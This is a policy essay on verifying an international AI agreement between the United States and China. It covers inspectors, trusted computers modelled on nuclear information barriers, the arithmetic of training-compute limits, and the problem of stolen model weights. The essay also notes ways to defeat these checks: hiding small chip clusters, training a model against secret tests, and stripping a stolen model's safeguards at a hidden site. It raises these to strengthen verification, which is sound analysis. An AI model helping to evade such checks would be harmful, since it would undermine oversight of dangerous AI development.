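Staff might know about a hidden project without having access to its code. Interviews with them could expose contradictions in a government's story, and a confidential channel could let an employee report a violation. But these interviews can closely resemble the steered conversations that RAND's experts feared spies would use to extract algorithmic secrets. Interviewers would need a narrow list of questions, and even then a researcher might reveal a method while explaining why a training run was legal.

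Governments can spy on each other without permission, so intelligence is useful for checking an agreement when cooperation breaks down. It is harder to use in public, because proving a violation may reveal the source and lose it. The accused government can also say the evidence was made up, as Beijing did when it rejected the American advisory of September 2026, which explained little of the basis for its findings.

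These proposals overlap a good deal. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack and colleagues, also combines inspectors, chip tracking, training records, chip features and interviews. Using more methods would make cheating harder, but each adds people or equipment that a spy could exploit.

### An answer without the secret behind it

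Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because measuring a warhead precisely can reveal its design. Since the 1990s, scientists have worked on devices called information barriers, which sit between the detector and the inspector. These devices compare the measurement with an agreed standard and show the inspector only whether the warhead passed.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used a simpler method. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without having to open the missiles.

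An AI version would use a small group of computers that both governments could guard. The developer would load its model and the inspectors their tests, and the computers would report only whether the model had passed. Both governments could then watch the memory being destroyed. Mauricio Baker and colleagues list such trusted computers among the equipment that several verification methods need but that has yet to be built.

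As with a nuclear information barrier, the inspected government would have to be sure that the device did not leak secrets, and the inspectors would have to be sure that its results were accurate. Each side would be suspicious if the other had built the device or had been alone with it. AI inspectors would also have to keep their tests secret, because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass them.

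Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, also point out that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure the harm an AI model could do. A pass from a sealed computer would therefore be more convincing for a rule on how much compute a developer used than for a rule against dangerous abilities. Checking compute is mostly arithmetic if the records are honest, but checking for dangerous abilities requires good tests.

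### What governments could use now

Governments could start with inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as deployable today but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding proposed audits would add short-notice visits, continuous checks for deception and the destruction of sample chips to examine their insides. The paper cites a judgement that such audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

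The more precise technical methods are further from ready. Mauricio Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers would have to design and test some of the equipment, and companies might have to replace insecure chips. This work could easily take years, while METR's findings suggest that AI models are improving faster than before.

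Some preparation could begin without a treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test a tap or a power meter on a small group of ordinary chips holding no valuable model, to learn whether the equipment works before either government has to risk a secret.

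There is political demand for verification, at least in the United States. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Public accounts of the dialogue so far mention incidents, risks and good practice, but no joint work on verification.

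### A training limit and a stolen copy

Most proposals for an AI agreement focus on training because it takes so many chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. In 100 days it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

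A run of 10^27 operations would therefore need about 290,000 chips for 100 days. At roughly one kilowatt a chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 290 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, so they would very likely reveal an undisguised site of this size.

Suppose a state steals a finished model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold 640 gigabytes, so the thief would need two servers. With 192-gigabyte chips, one server would be enough, with some room for the working data.

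The thief has used 8 or 16 chips to get round a limit that would otherwise have required 290,000. Inspectors would have almost no chance of spotting those chips from outside, since even 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary-looking cooling equipment.

A lower training limit would not solve the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would restrict both large-scale training and dangerous research. The draft sets its ban at 10^24 operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and calls for monitoring any group of chips as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Two H100 servers would fall under that rule, but the rule would not help anyone find them.

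The lower limit also makes secret training easier to hide. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, and those chips would fit into three shipping containers. The draft proposes moving chips into monitored buildings, tracking new ones from the factory, and switching off any whose use inspectors cannot verify. This could work well for chips that inspectors know about, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the limit falls.

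A training limit might make stolen weights more valuable. Without a limit, newer models would overtake a stolen one within months or a few years. If an agreement stopped everyone from training better models, a copy of the best existing model would stay near the frontier for as long as the agreement lasted. Thieves would therefore have a strong reason to steal the weights just before the agreement took effect.

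### What inspectors could still watch

A government could easily hide a stolen model that it ran for a few people, but it would struggle to hide one that served a whole economy or army. Using the model on thousands of research problems at once, for example, would take far more than two servers. Mauricio Baker and colleagues designed their six verification layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they might detect the most powerful uses of a stolen model even if they missed the theft.

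Concealment would weaken this protection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips would take about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 operations, while 100,000 would take under ten months. So inspections might delay a thief trying to train the next model but could not guarantee that the thief would fail.

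Modifying the stolen model is easier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training an existing model. Sixteen chips would take about six months to reach it, and 1,000 chips would take three days. Inspectors could enforce this limit at declared data centres, where they could check what the chips were doing. They would probably miss a state that trained away a stolen model's safeguards at a small hidden site, especially as that might take much less compute than the limit.

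The best chance of controlling small-scale use is to act before a theft. Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features or taps might one day confirm that a model remains contained, for example because every copy is encrypted and only approved chips can decrypt it. A thief could then not run a stolen copy without also stealing the keys or breaking the chips' security. The method would not control copies that had already escaped, and it depends on the chip features that are furthest from ready.

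Inspectors would also have to avoid disrupting ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. A rule covering every pair of AI servers would apply to universities, hospitals and small companies. Limiting it to large data centres would be less intrusive, but would leave more servers where a stolen model could run without inspection.

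### Secrecy after a theft

A government that has just had a model stolen by a rival will probably tighten security. It may move its best projects to isolated sites, tell fewer people about them and keep foreign visitors out. These steps are sensible, but they also remove the evidence that would reassure the rival that the government is keeping to an agreement. Fewer employees know enough to report a violation, and fewer building permits, sales records and company documents become public.

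The government might also place the project under military protection. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that would make inspections more necessary, because outsiders would have less information of their own, and more dangerous, because an inspector on site might see unrelated military secrets.

If the United States kept inspectors out of a laboratory because it feared another theft, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding forbidden training. Mauricio Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This rule stops cheats from escaping blame by refusing inspections, but as Iraq's example shows, it can lead inspectors to the wrong conclusion when a government has another reason to refuse.

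Inspectors from a third country might reduce the fear if both governments accepted them. The inspected government could also supply the room and electricity, while the other government chose the equipment at random from a stock both had checked. These procedures would reduce the trust an inspection requires, but they would not restore trust after a theft.

### Putting security into the treaty

A treaty could require each party to protect its most dangerous models against theft. A 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material set a precedent by obliging governments to protect such material at home. An AI treaty could name a standard, such as one of RAND's security levels, and give developers time to reach it. This requirement would benefit both parties, since neither wants a criminal group to get such a model.

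Checking whether a laboratory met its security duties would again risk exposing secrets, because a description of its defences would help someone break in. Some checks would expose less. Mauricio Baker and colleagues think that network taps and chip features could confirm compliance with some computer security rules, and that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees were following security practices that affected their daily work. A trusted third party might also try to break in and report only whether it had succeeded, though if it did succeed, it would know how to get past the defences.

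The treaty could also ban the parties from copying each other's weights for any purpose, and from keeping, using or passing on a stolen copy. If it still allowed them to spy on what a rival's models can do, they would have to decide in advance how to respond to a break-in where nothing was stolen.

Proving that a government has a stolen copy of a model would be difficult. The victim could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code that identifies the file without revealing its contents. But even a little further training would change the fingerprint. To recognise an altered copy, the inspectors would have to compare both models inside a trusted computer, which would require the accused government to hand over the right model.

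A ban would also need to address thefts that happened before the treaty. The parties could declare any foreign weights they held and delete them in front of inspectors, but nobody could confirm that no other copy remained. A more realistic rule would limit how each party could use stolen models at large declared sites, where inspectors could check, and would treat any undeclared copy found later as a violation.

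A treaty could phase in security duties and inspections together, because tighter security alone could alarm a rival. As a government moved its most capable models to a more secure site, it would also give inspectors an agreed way to check how much compute the site was using and whether the models had passed the required tests.
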